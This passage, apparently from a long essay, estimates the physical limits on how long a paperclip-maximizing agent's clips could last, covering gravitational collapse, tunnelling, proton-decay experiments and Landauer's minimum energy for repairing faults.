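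Clips that drift freely will sometimes collide. The average wait for a collision is 1/(nσv), where n is the number of objects per unit of volume, σ is the target area and v is the relative speed. *The Interstellar Interlopers* puts the average wait before a drifting body hits a star at about 10^17 years. Other clips are closer than stars. If they are a kilometre apart, each with a target area of one square centimetre and a relative speed of one centimetre a second, a clip hits another about once in 30 million years. Ten times the spacing makes the wait a thousand times longer.

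Gravity would spoil this arrangement first. A cloud of clips at rest, whatever its size, collapses in a time t = √(3π/32Gρ), where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the cloud's average density. One-gram clips a kilometre apart would come together in about 2,100 years, and clips 1,000 kilometres apart in about 67 million. The herders in *The Last Paperclip* exist to prevent this collapse. Putting the cloud into orbit around something would delay it, but the clips would still pass close to one another and change each other's paths.

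If dark energy is constant, clips spaced widely enough need no herders. Dark energy overcomes gravity and pushes a cloud of clips apart once the density of matter in the cloud is less than twice that of dark energy. For one-gram clips far from anything massive, this happens at a spacing of about 44,000 kilometres. At that spacing, the 2.7 × 10^50 clips made from solid bodies within reach would take up about a millionth of the space inside the horizon.

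However, the agent would give up the ability to repair the clips, since each would end up alone inside its own horizon. Without a pile to shield them, the clips would also receive the full dose of cosmic rays.

### How large a pile can be

Keeping the clips together has a limit too, because a large enough pile crushes its own centre. In a solid ball of radius R and uniform density ρ, gravity pulls each layer inward with the mass beneath it. Adding up the weight of the layers from the surface to the centre gives a central pressure of

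P ≈ (2π/3)Gρ²R²

Iron has a density of 7,870 kilograms per cubic metre, and ordinary steel yields (deforms permanently) at about 250 megapascals. The pressure reaches that value when R is about 170 kilometres. This is a conservative limit. A larger ball may still keep its shape, because metal under equal pressure from every side doesn't change shape, and the pressure near the centre of a ball is almost equal in all directions.

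Loose clips have no such protection, because they touch at a few points and bend in between. A steel wire one millimetre thick, resting on supports a centimetre apart, bends permanently under a load of about 10 newtons, the weight of a litre of water on Earth. Spread over a square centimetre, that load is a pressure of 0.1 megapascals. If steel fills a tenth of the pile's volume, the centre reaches that pressure when the pile's radius is about 35 kilometres. The estimate is crude, but it leaves a wide range of workable sizes, from the few metres of clips needed to stop most cosmic rays up to tens of kilometres.

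### What size should a paperclip be?

One online essay considers these problems for paperclips and what size a maximizer should make them. The smallest clip is a wire one atom thick, which breaks as soon as a single atom moves, and the largest collapse under their own weight. Ordinary clips, the essay argues, have both problems. A large enough pile would form a planet with a molten core, while in open space cosmic rays would destroy the clips faster than anyone could make them. It concludes that maximizing paperclips is impossible.

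The claim about cosmic rays is wrong even if the clips decay quickly, because continuing to make clips never reduces their number. Suppose a factory makes p clips a year and each lasts L years on average. If N clips exist, about N/L of them fail every year, so the total changes by p − N/L. When there are few clips, few fail, so the total rises until failures match production, at N = pL, and then stays there. A factory that makes a million clips a year, each with an average life of a billion years, ends up with 10^15 of them.

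Once the raw material is gone, the factory can only rebuild broken clips. If a clip lasts L years on average and its pieces take r years to find and remake, the share of material in clips is L/(L + r). If clips last a billion years and rebuilding takes a thousand, all but a millionth of the steel is in clips at any time. Only atoms that scatter beyond recovery accumulate as waste, though the essay treats broken clips in general that way. One reader replied that limits on size and durability simply set the maximum a maximizer can reach.

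The essay is right that small clips break sooner, but the same amount of steel can yield far more object-years as small clips than as a large one. A 100-atom clip that is destroyed by its first displacement would last about 30 billion years at today's rate for iron. The steel in a one-gram clip would make 10^20 of these, so the large clip would have to last 3 × 10^30 years to produce as many object-years. The small clips would need cold, empty space, since hot gas would strip them almost at once. But unless its goal specifies a size, the agent should probably make its clips as small as the definition of a paperclip allows. I expect that definition to affect the total object-years more than any of the decay rates.

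At the other extreme, the essay's guess is that the largest possible clip would be about the size of Australia. That is far larger than the 170 kilometres for a solid ball, but a long, thin clip can be much longer than a ball is wide because the pressure inside it depends mainly on its thickness. The essay also proposes keeping giant clips several light-years apart so that cosmic expansion separates them. By the same density test as before, clips with the mass of an iron ball 100 kilometres in radius would need to be only about 0.15 light-years apart.

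### Cold matter still flows

Suppose the agent has dealt with all of this, and its clips are pure, coated, shielded and close to absolute zero. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, calculated how long a solid in that condition would keep its shape. Its atoms have no heat to carry them over a barrier, but quantum mechanics gives each a tiny chance of appearing on the other side, which physicists call tunnelling. The average wait is

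T = T₀ × e^S

where T₀ is the time of one vibration and S, the action, measures how hard the barrier is to cross. For a barrier of average height U and thickness d, and an atom of mass M, the action is roughly

S = √(8MUd²/ħ²)

Dyson used typical values for atoms in a solid. The barrier's height is a tenth of the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, or 1.36 electronvolts, and its thickness is the radius of that atom, about 5 × 10^-11 metres. The atom's mass is its atomic weight A multiplied by the mass of a proton. With these values everything cancels except A and the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's:

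S = √(2A × 1,836/5) ≈ 27√A

Iron has an atomic weight of 56, so S is about 200 and e^S is about 7 × 10^86. With a vibration time of around 10^-14 seconds, an atom changes places about once in 10^65 years. Dyson concluded that over longer periods even the most rigid material behaves like a liquid. A rock flows into a sphere under its own gravity. In something as light as a paperclip, surface tension would instead pull the wire into a bead.

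Tunnelling doesn't depend on temperature, so cooling stops helping once atoms mostly tunnel through the barrier rather than using heat to get over it. For Dyson's barrier this happens below about 80 kelvin, and space is already colder than that.

The estimate of 10^65 years is very uncertain because it depends exponentially on S. Neighbouring atoms in iron are nearly five times as far apart as the thickness Dyson assumed, so the real barrier could well be wider. Doubling its width doubles S to 400 and raises the wait to about 10^152 years. The clip would also take much longer to become a bead than an atom takes to make one jump, because an atom moving at random has to make about 10^13 jumps to cross a millimetre.

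Heavier atoms tunnel less, so with the same barrier a tungsten clip would keep its shape for more than 10^137 years. For carbon, which is much lighter, the formula gives only about 10^19 years. The carbon in steel would therefore start to migrate long before the iron did, though the iron would still hold a steel clip in shape. If protons decay, all of these objects will be gone well before their iron begins to flow.

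The table gives the timescales for one-gram steel clips under present conditions, except where it states otherwise.

| Process | Timescale | Does shielding prevent it? | Does cold? | Does spacing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms hopping over a one-electronvolt barrier | 2 hours at 300 K, 10^147 years at 30 K | No | Yes | No |
| Evaporation | 10^51 years per surface atom at 300 K | No | Yes | No |
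| Displacement by cosmic rays | 3 × 10^12 years per atom, far longer once supernovae stop | Yes, with several metres | No | No |
| Erosion by gas and dust | Probably billions of years inside a galaxy | Yes | No | Only by moving clips out of galaxies |
| Decay of uranium impurities | Half of it every 4.5 × 10^9 years | No | No | No, but refining does |
| Cold welding | On contact between bare surfaces | Yes, with a coating | No | Yes |
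| Collision with a star | 10^17 years | No | No | Only by moving clips out of galaxies |
| Collapse of a cloud of clips | 2,100 years at 1 km apart | No | No | Yes, beyond about 44,000 km |
| Crushing in a pile | As soon as the radius passes about 35 km | No | No | Yes |
| Tunnelling | 10^65 years or more per atom | No | No | No |

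## What if matter itself does not last?

Proton decay, unlike heat or cosmic rays, would do damage that no repair could reverse. A machine's steel would slowly turn into lighter particles and radiation, and repairs could only rearrange the matter that was left. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, and experiments show that if protons do decay, they take far longer to do so than galaxies take to break up.

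### Why protons might decay

An iron nucleus usually contains 26 protons and 30 neutrons, together called nucleons. Each nucleon consists of three quarks, and the proton is the lightest three-quark particle. Conservation of energy and electric charge would still allow a proton to decay, for instance into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a pion, a short-lived particle with about a seventh of the proton's mass. Physicists explain the proton's survival with a further rule that baryon number, which is +1 for each nucleon and −1 for each antinucleon, never changes. The rule fits every experiment so far, but nobody knows a deeper principle that requires it.

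Grand unified theories break this rule. They describe the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force, and group quarks in the same families as leptons, which include electrons and neutrinos. Members of a family can turn into one another by exchanging a very heavy particle. Two of a proton's quarks could become a positron and an antiquark this way, and the antiquark would pair with the remaining quark to make a pion.

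The heavier the exchanged particle, the rarer the decay. In units where ħ and the speed of light equal 1, the lifetime is roughly

τ ≈ M⁴/(α²m⁵)

where M is the mass of the heavy particle, m is the mass of the proton and α, about 1/40, is the strength of the unified force. Most theories put M between 10^24 and 10^25 electronvolts. The lower value gives about 5 × 10^31 years and the higher one 10,000 times as long. Experiments have already ruled out the simplest theories, known as minimal SU(5), with and without supersymmetry. More elaborate ones based on a larger symmetry, SO(10), predict lifetimes beyond the present limits, as Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026) explain in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*.

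### Watching a tank of water

If protons last 10^34 years on average, physicists can detect their decay by watching 10^34 of them for a year, since about one should decay in that time. Super-Kamiokande is a tank of 50,000 tonnes of very pure water, 1,000 metres under a mountain in Japan. The central 22,500 tonnes contain about 7.5 × 10^33 protons, so with that average lifetime, one would decay about every 16 months.

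If a proton decayed into a positron and a neutral pion, the two would fly off in opposite directions, and the pion would turn almost at once into two gamma rays. The positron and gamma rays would produce charged particles moving faster than light travels in water, which give off cones of light. More than 11,000 sensors on the walls record each cone as a fuzzy ring. For a real decay, the energies should add up to the mass of a proton and the momenta should nearly cancel. Neutrinos from the atmosphere occasionally produce a similar pattern, so the researchers calculate how many false alarms to expect.

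*Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) covers 22 years of data, equivalent to watching 1.5 × 10^35 protons for a year. It found no decays into a positron and a neutral pion. With 90 percent confidence, that excludes any decay rate that would have produced an average of 2.3 or more detections. A perfect detector would have set a lower limit of about 6.5 × 10^34 years on the proton's lifetime for this decay. The search misses more than half of such decays, partly because an oxygen nucleus can absorb the pion before it escapes, so the actual limit is 2.4 × 10^34 years.

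In April 2026, the collaboration still treated this as its latest published result on that decay. That month, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) published *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*. They looked for decays with a second pion, which some theorists expect to be about as common. They found one candidate of each type, compared with an expected 0.49 and 0.90 false alarms. Liu and colleagues searched for decays in which an invisible particle carries away half the energy. Neutron decay matters too, because neutrons make up more than half of a steel clip. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0* (2025) gives a limit for it.

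| Decay | Shortest lifetime still allowed, in years |
|---|---|
| Proton to positron and neutral pion | 2.4 × 10^34 |
| Proton to antimuon and neutral pion | 1.6 × 10^34 |
| Proton to positron and two neutral pions | 7.2 × 10^33 |
| Proton to antimuon and two neutral pions | 4.5 × 10^33 |
| Proton to positron and an invisible particle | 1.7 × 10^33 |
| Proton to antimuon and an invisible particle | 6.1 × 10^32 |
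| Proton to neutrino and charged pion | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| Neutron to neutrino and neutral pion | 1.4 × 10^33 |

(An antimuon is a heavier relative of the positron.)

### One kind of decay or every kind

Each of these limits applies to a single kind of decay, or channel. The experiments constrain τ/B, the lifetime divided by the fraction of decays that go through that channel. If only one proton decay in a hundred produced a positron and a neutral pion, the limit of 2.4 × 10^34 years would mean only that the proton's lifetime is at least 2.4 × 10^32 years.

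A proton could also decay in a way nobody has searched for, or into particles that leave no trace. Experiments can still look for the gamma ray that a nucleus often gives off as it settles after losing a nucleon, but such searches are much less sensitive. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) puts the limit that holds for every decay channel at about 10^29 years. The clips' guaranteed lifetime is therefore more than 100,000 times shorter than the best-known limit suggests.

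Two newer detectors will extend the search. JUNO, in southern China, began taking data in August 2025 with 20,000 tonnes of a liquid that glows when charged particles pass through it. It is well suited to detecting decays into a neutrino and a kaon, which supersymmetric theories favour, because the kaon moves too slowly to make a cone of light in water but still makes JUNO's liquid glow. Ten years of data should raise the lower limit on the proton's lifetime for that decay from about 6 × 10^33 years to about 10^34 years. Hyper-Kamiokande, which should start in about 2028, will have roughly eight times as much usable water as Super-Kamiokande and could reach about 10^35 years for decays into a positron and a neutral pion. If neither detector finds a decay, the lower limits will rise, but protons could still decay too slowly for either to detect.

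### How a clip would wear away

A one-gram clip contains 6 × 10^23 nucleons. If they last 2.4 × 10^34 years on average, the clip loses one about every 4 × 10^10 years, or three times the present age of the universe. If their average lifetime is 10^29 years, it loses one about every 170,000 years.

The share of the mass remaining after time t is e^(−t/τ). If a clip stops counting as a clip once it has lost a tenth of its mass, then a clip left alone lasts τ × ln(1/0.9), or 0.105τ. That is 2.5 × 10^33 years with the longer lifetime and 10^28 years with the shorter one.

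This is probably generous. By then, an average iron nucleus would have lost five or six of its 56 nucleons, and fewer than one in 300 would be intact. Most of the others would have become lighter metals such as chromium and titanium. Each decay would also make the rest of the nucleus recoil, knocking hundreds of atoms out of place. Over the whole period, that adds up to at least hundreds of displacements per atom, compared with the 23 that the tungsten rods at Los Alamos survived.

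### What merging can gain

An agent can melt down ten worn clips and make nine whole ones. If it keeps doing this, the number of whole clips falls as N₀e^(−t/τ), where N₀ is the starting number. The total over all time is N₀τ object-years. The same clips left alone would give 0.105N₀τ, so recycling them gives about 9.5 times as many object-years.

Merging can't do much better, because a nucleon lasts τ years on average whichever clip it is in. Letting every clip wear down to 90 percent of its mass and holding it there would raise the gain to 10.5. A stricter standard makes upkeep more valuable without raising the maximum. If a clip had to have at least half of its iron nuclei intact, it would last only 0.012τ without upkeep, and upkeep could gain a factor of about 80. The agent would then have to rebuild nuclei as well as melt metal.

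Even a bounded gain can justify a lot of upkeep. With a factor of 9.5, the agent could spend up to 89 percent of its material on repair machines and still have a net gain. About 99 percent of the object-years would come in the first 4.6 proton lifetimes. If the agent could keep a stock of 2.7 × 10^50 clips all in one place, it would take about 116 proton lifetimes to shrink to a single clip.

The tenth of a gram that a clip loses to decay releases 9 × 10^12 joules, billions of times the energy needed to melt the clip. But at the longer lifetime, the power is only about 10^-28 watts, and most of the energy would escape from a thin wire. Stored fuel decays too, so the agent has a limited time to use it.

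### Could the agent make new protons?

Particle accelerators routinely turn energy into new protons, but each one comes with an antiproton, because every reaction physicists have observed conserves baryon number. The agent would have to spend energy on both and keep them apart, since they destroy each other on contact. It could use both if its definition of a paperclip allowed antimatter. A clip of anti-iron would have the same shape and mass as an ordinary one.

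If protons can decay, the reverse reaction can happen too, and the agent could make protons without antiprotons. Many unified theories conserve only electric charge and B − L, which is baryon number minus lepton number (electrons and neutrinos count as +1 and their antiparticles as −1). A hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, so its charge and B − L are both zero, the same as for light, and light could therefore become hydrogen. An iron atom has 56 nucleons and 26 electrons, so its B − L is 30, and making one from light would mean releasing 30 neutrinos to balance it.

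Conservation laws therefore don't rule out replacing lost matter, but the heavy particle that makes decay slow also makes the reverse process slow. Making protons this way at a useful rate would take collisions tens or hundreds of billions of times as energetic as those in today's largest accelerator. Heat might be an easier route, because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts that leptons and baryons turn into each other freely above about 10^15 kelvin. But this process doesn't change B − L (baryon number minus lepton number), and a hot gas in which B − L was zero would produce as many antibaryons as baryons.

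Replacing lost nucleons would also take energy, and the agent would gain nothing by burning clips to get it. It would need another source, such as dark matter, black holes or the decays themselves. If it could turn a fraction r of the lost nucleons' energy back into nucleons, the total object-years would rise from N₀τ to N₀τ/(1 − r), so recovering half would double the total. Recovering all of it would remove the limit, but neutrinos would carry some energy away because they pass through almost any barrier, and making iron releases more of them.

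### Tiny black holes

Gravity might destroy protons even if every unified theory is wrong. A black hole does not preserve the number of baryons that fell into it, and it evaporates into whatever particles are light enough. Quantum theory suggests that tiny black holes may briefly appear and vanish. If one swallowed the quarks of a proton, a positron and other light particles might come out. Dyson knew of this argument in 1979 but assumed for simplicity that protons are stable.

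The natural mass for such a black hole is the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^-5 grams, at which quantum effects on gravity become strong. With that mass and α equal to 1, the formula for τ gives about 10^45 years. This timescale is a guess, because there is no tested theory of quantum gravity to show whether the formula applies.

### If protons are stable

Much slower processes would then take over. Dyson calculated that nuclei would tunnel towards iron, which he took as the end point for all other elements. Light nuclei would fuse, and heavy ones would split or give off alpha particles. Two nuclei would take about 10^1500 years to merge into iron, because the action S is about 3,500, compared with 200 for an iron atom that moves to a neighbouring site. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom, 2024) cites a later estimate of up to 10^1100 years for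 white dwarfs, where nuclei are packed much more tightly.

This would barely change a steel clip, since nearly all of it is already iron. A tungsten clip holds its shape for longer, but it would eventually turn into iron too.

Ordinary matter could also tunnel into a black hole. By Dyson's estimate, the wait is

T = T₀ × e^(120N^(4/3))

where N is the number of electrons in the smallest piece of iron that can become a black hole. Once one had formed, it would soon swallow the rest of the object. The result depends almost entirely on how small a black hole can be, and Dyson considered four possibilities.

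| Smallest possible black hole | What would last forever |
|---|---|
| No minimum | Nothing |
| 2 × 10^-5 grams (the Planck mass) | Dust grains up to about 0.1 mm across |
| 3 × 10^14 grams | Anything lighter than that |
| 4 × 10^33 grams (about two Suns) | Planets and anything smaller |

Dyson thought the Planck mass was the most likely minimum mass for a black hole, because in Stephen Hawking's theory black holes shrink to about that mass before they disappear. Objects heavier than this would then collapse into black holes after about 10^(10^26) years. This figure is uncertain because the formula treats gravity classically, but a black hole that small is a quantum object.

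If it is right, the agent can avoid the problem by making smaller clips. A one-gram clip is 50,000 times heavier than the limit, but if the same steel were divided into more than 50,000 separate clips, they would never collapse and no one would have to watch over them.

### Would a clip evaporate?

Falcke and colleagues propose that everything evaporates much sooner, even if protons are stable. Physicists usually explain that black holes evaporate because they have horizons, but they argue that curved space is enough. Pairs of particles constantly appear and annihilate in empty space. Where gravity differs slightly from place to place, it could pull some pairs apart before they annihilate, and their energy would come from the mass of the object that curves the space.

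The calculated lifetime depends mainly on density, ρ, and is proportional to ρ^(−3/2). It is about 10^68 years for a neutron star, 10^78 for a white dwarf and 10^90 for something as dense as water. For steel, the formula gives about 10^89 years, so a one-gram clip would lose a nucleon about once in 10^65 years.

Falcke and colleagues are cautious about applying this to small objects. A single pair has far less energy than a nucleon, and they say it is unclear whether an isolated nucleon could decay this way. They also assume the object absorbs the particles produced inside it. At the density of steel, those particles would have wavelengths of hundreds of millions of kilometres, so a paperclip could hardly absorb them.

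Other physicists doubt that the effect exists. The method is modelled on a well-understood prediction that a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles from empty space. *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"* (Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla, 2023) tests the formula on cases with known answers. For a purely magnetic field, which creates no particles, the formula gives a negative number. For parallel electric and magnetic fields of equal strength, it gives zero, although particles should appear. *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (Wondrak, van Suijlekom and Falcke, 2023) responds that the formula is an approximation and omits terms needed for magnetic fields.

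That answer doesn't address a test without a magnetic field. *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime* (Hertzberg and Loeb, 2023) applies the method to a universe containing only constant dark energy. For the simplest kind of particle, the method predicts that empty space is 4.3 times hotter than the accepted de Sitter temperature and produces particles 52 times too fast.

*Nonlocal effective action and particle creation in D dimensions* (Boasso, Franchino Viñas and Mazzitelli, 2024) raises the most damaging objection for a paperclip. Making a pair of particles takes energy, and a weak gravitational field can supply it only by changing over time. The field of a cold clip drifting through space doesn't change, so it should create no particles. Falcke and colleagues concede that there is little hope of ever testing their effect on a large object. The agent would have little reason to plan for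 this effect.

If the prediction turned out to be right, the agent could again respond by merging worn clips. For objects too light for their own gravity to matter, the predicted loss follows the same law as radioactive decay, so merging would gain the same factor of about 9.5.

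## What does it cost in energy to correct a fault?

Most damage to a clip only displaces its atoms. Putting them back lowers the clip's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy this takes. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated that minimum in 1961 while studying how much power computers need. It is so small that fuel for repairs would take up very little of an agent's material, even though practical methods use far more energy.

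### The price of one bit

Suppose a memory holds one bit and is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1. Its entropy is one bit, or k ln 2 in thermodynamic units. A machine then resets the memory to 0 without checking what it held. Only one state is now possible, so the memory's entropy has fallen to zero.

Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. A heat bath at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it absorbs heat Q, which gives

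Q ≥ kT ln 2

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of memory at 300 kelvin releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The memory has the same energy in both states, so this heat has to come from work that the machine does.

The minimum energy needed to correct a fault depends on how uncertain the memory's state was. If the machine's designer knows that the memory holds 1, changing it to 0 removes no entropy and has no minimum energy requirement. If the state is uncertain, the correction releases heat of at least T multiplied by the entropy removed, where T is the temperature of the surroundings.

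Bennett and colleagues point out that anything below its maximum entropy can absorb the entropy from correcting errors, using one bit of negentropy per bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky. The clip with one half at 400 kelvin and the other at 300 had about 5 × 10^20 bits of negentropy. At 73 bits per displaced atom, that would be enough to put back 7 × 10^18 atoms. The energy requirement in joules applies when the entropy has to leave as heat. It falls as the sky cools, though whether that makes waiting worthwhile is a separate dispute.

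### Matter as well as memory

The derivation doesn't depend on the two states representing 0 and 1. A gas molecule that could be in either half of a box has one bit of entropy for the same reason, and pushing it into the left half with a piston takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) bases a general measure of technology on this point. It defines an operation as any event that sets a two-valued property of matter to a chosen value, whatever the value was before. If the earlier value was random, the operation must release at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules at 2.725 kelvin, the temperature of today's sky. Choosing among W equally likely arrangements counts as log2 W operations. The minimum per operation is the same for placing an atom, adding a link to a long molecule or setting the spin of a nucleus,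 so an agent can't lower it by working on smaller parts.

A machine can approach this minimum but not reach it, because a radiator loses heat to the sky only while it is warmer than the sky. Refrigerating the workshop doesn't help, because the refrigerator has to do work to pump the heat out, and the total energy used still depends on the temperature at which the heat finally leaves.

The minimum energy applies only where the earlier state was random, as it is when undoing random damage. Bending fresh wire into clips has no minimum energy per clip, because copying a known pattern into clean material removes no entropy from that material.

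Cells already work fairly near this scale. By Gurses's figures, a ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, uses about 32 times the room-temperature energy floor for each bit of the design it follows. A logic gate on a 2023 chip uses more than 200,000 times the floor each time it switches.

### Reversible computation

Ordinary computers erase information constantly. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0 alone. If the gate keeps no other record of its inputs, it has discarded information and must release heat.

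In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can avoid this by keeping every intermediate result, so that each step can be reversed. These results would soon fill its memory, so once the computer has the answer, it copies the answer into a blank register and runs the computation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks. Only the input and the answer remain, and no step has to release a minimum amount of heat. Friction still produces some heat, but less as the machine runs more slowly.

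Faults are different because they bring in randomness from outside. When a cosmic ray flips a bit, the computer has no record of the ray and can't run the collision backwards. Sandberg and colleagues note that the computer can put off erasing the bad bit by swapping it for a blank one from a store of spares. But the spares gradually fill with random contents, and the computer has to use energy to erase them before reusing them.

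Much of the entropy removed in correcting a fault is uncertainty about where the fault is. Suppose each bit in a large memory has one chance in a million of having flipped since the last check. Finding and fixing a flipped bit then removes about 21 bits of entropy, nearly all of it uncertainty about which bit had flipped. If faults were a thousand times rarer, fixing each one would remove about ten more bits of entropy, but the total removed would be hundreds of times smaller. The energy needed to maintain the memory therefore depends more on how often bits flip than on the energy needed to fix each one.

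### Testing the limit

Landauer's principle went untested for about fifty years, and a minority of physicists and philosophers doubted the argument for it. The heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure with a thermometer. Experimenters eventually tested the principle by tracking a single particle and calculating the heat from its motion and the known forces on it.

In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe in detail the first such test, which they and three colleagues published in 2012. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, two micrometres wide, in water. The laser switched rapidly between two spots a micrometre apart, so the bead could rest at either, and its position stood for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the spots, moved the water past the bead to push it to the 0 side, and turned the laser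 back up.

Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating the trend to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT, and the individual averages had error bars of 0.15 kT. In some single runs the bead released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water did part of the work. The principle allows this because it limits only the average. A weakness of the test was that the bead ended on the wrong side in at least one run in twenty, so the averages were based on runs in which the push had succeeded.

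Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They tracked a particle 200 nanometres wide with a camera and applied electric forces a hundred times a second, so that it moved as if in a landscape with two valleys separated by a barrier. Erasing the bit took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. They then lowered and raised the barrier in the same way without pushing the particle to either side. The particle could still end up in either valley, so this erased nothing and took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

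That control is the best evidence that the energy is needed to reduce the number of possible states. Moving the particle takes almost no energy if the movement is slow enough. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical experiment that supports the same conclusion, in which charge crossed a resistor without erasing any information and released much less energy than kT ln 2.

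Newer devices come closer to the limit. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that stores a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating strip. Erasing the bit slowly uses an amount of energy within 1 percent of the limit. Faster erasure takes more. With the simplest procedure, the extra energy is about 4.2 kT divided by the number of vibrations the erasure lasts, so an erasure of twenty vibrations, or about a fiftieth of a second, takes an extra 0.2 kT. An agent with billions of years between faults could erase slowly enough to make this extra energy negligible.

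One recent result appears to violate the limit. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) used a similar strip and a feedback circuit that slightly delayed the switch from one valley to the other. Erasing a bit then took only 78 percent of the limit.

The explanation draws on Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to extract work without using energy. The demon has to remember what it sees, and erasing its memory takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained. In the experiment, the circuit stores which side the strip came from. With a long enough delay, the measured energy use would fall to zero, but the circuit would then hold a hidden bit that takes exactly kT ln 2 of energy to erase. For the same reason, an agent can't save energy by inspecting each fault before correcting it, unless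 it never needs to reuse the memory that stores the results.

Other apparent exceptions come from how a bit is defined. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) cites an experiment in which a particle stored a bit by sitting in one of two unequal energy valleys, and erasing the bit took less than kT ln 2 of energy. This is consistent with Landauer's principle because moving the particle into the roomier valley removes less entropy.

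Everyday computer memory does much worse, and speed is only part of the reason. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted single electrons in a silicon cell of the kind most computers use for working memory. However slowly they erased it, the heat stayed above the limit, and it grew as they demanded fewer errors. Such a cell stores its bit as charge on a capacitor, whose energy has only one minimum. Neither the 0 nor the 1 sits at that minimum, so at the start of each erasure the charge moves to it and releases energy as heat. The researchers expect the same problem in many other circuits made of transistors and capacitors. A long-lived agent would do better with a memory in which both states are stable.

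In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of electric current, back and forth between two resting places in a superconducting niobium film at 4.2 kelvin, not far above the temperature of the sky. A full cycle used as little as four times Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Their method couldn't measure a true erasure, but in their simulation an erasure used about five times the limit at 150,000 cycles a second.

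*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a more general version of the principle on ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms. The experiment erased no bits, but the changes in energy and entropy matched the theory. No experiment comes close to the 10^-30 kelvin of the far future, so the case for the principle at that temperature rests on the second law of thermodynamics.

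### How a stored bit fails

A bit can escape from its valley by going over the barrier or through it. Heat carries it over at a rate proportional to e^(−E/kT), as with atoms hopping in a solid, so long storage takes surprisingly little energy. With 10^13 attempts a second, Gurses calculates that a barrier of 30 kT holds for about a second and one of 71 kT for 14.6 billion years. By the same formula, 10^100 years would take a barrier of about 277 kT, less than four times as high. The barrier's energy has to be supplied only once, since the memory doesn't use it up while storing the bit.

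Cooling doesn't stop a bit from tunnelling. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the chance of tunnelling the same way Dyson did for atoms in a cold rock. It falls exponentially with the width of the barrier and with the square root of the moving mass.

Heavy particles tunnel through a barrier far less often than light ones. An electron gets through a barrier one electronvolt high and a tenth of a nanometre wide on about one attempt in three, while an iron atom gets through on about one in 10^142. An agent that wants its instructions to last should therefore store them in the positions of heavy atoms rather than in trapped electrons, or make its barriers much wider.

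### Refreshing a bit

Many memories don't wait for a bit to flip. They refresh it, which means pushing it back towards the middle of its valley before it can wander out. Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, calculated the least energy this takes. If the bit's position has spread out to a width σ₂ and a refresh squeezes it back to σ₁, the minimum cost is

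kT ln(σ₂/σ₁)

Experimenters tested the formula for the minimum heat with a small magnet on a vibrating strip. They narrowed the spread of its position, repeating this about 500 times for each setting. The heat came closer to the predicted minimum as they worked more slowly.

The total energy needed to keep a bit for a given time can, in principle, be arbitrarily close to zero, because frequent refreshes can be very gentle, leaving the bit's spread within its energy valley almost as wide as it would be without them. In practice, each refresh takes time and involves friction, and a memory under constant refresh is never available for use. The zero-energy limit amounts to durability, since a bit resting in a deep valley needs hardly any refreshing. Atoms in a cold crystal are similar, because one that moves slightly off its site returns without help.

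Chiuchiù and colleagues also found that refreshing can't preserve a bit forever. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from squeezing a position to zero width, so the bit always has some chance of escaping before the next refresh. In their example, with valleys a nanometre apart and a refresh every 6.6 milliseconds, the bit could last about 2 years with a one-in-a-million chance of loss, or about 200 years with a one-in-10,000 chance.

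Those lifetimes apply to one design, and a higher or wider barrier would extend them. A more serious limitation is that refreshing can't detect a bit that has already flipped, so it preserves the wrong value. Correcting the flip requires comparing spare copies, and clearing the record of the error brings back the energy requirement for erasure.

### Repairing one clip

Real repairs take far more energy than the theoretical minimum, which can be calculated for a one-gram iron clip. Suppose a cosmic ray has knocked one atom out of its site. This adds about 73 bits of entropy, because the hole could be at any atomic site in the clip. Removing that entropy at 2.7 kelvin takes at least 2.6 × 10^-23 joules per bit, or about 2 × 10^-21 joules in total.

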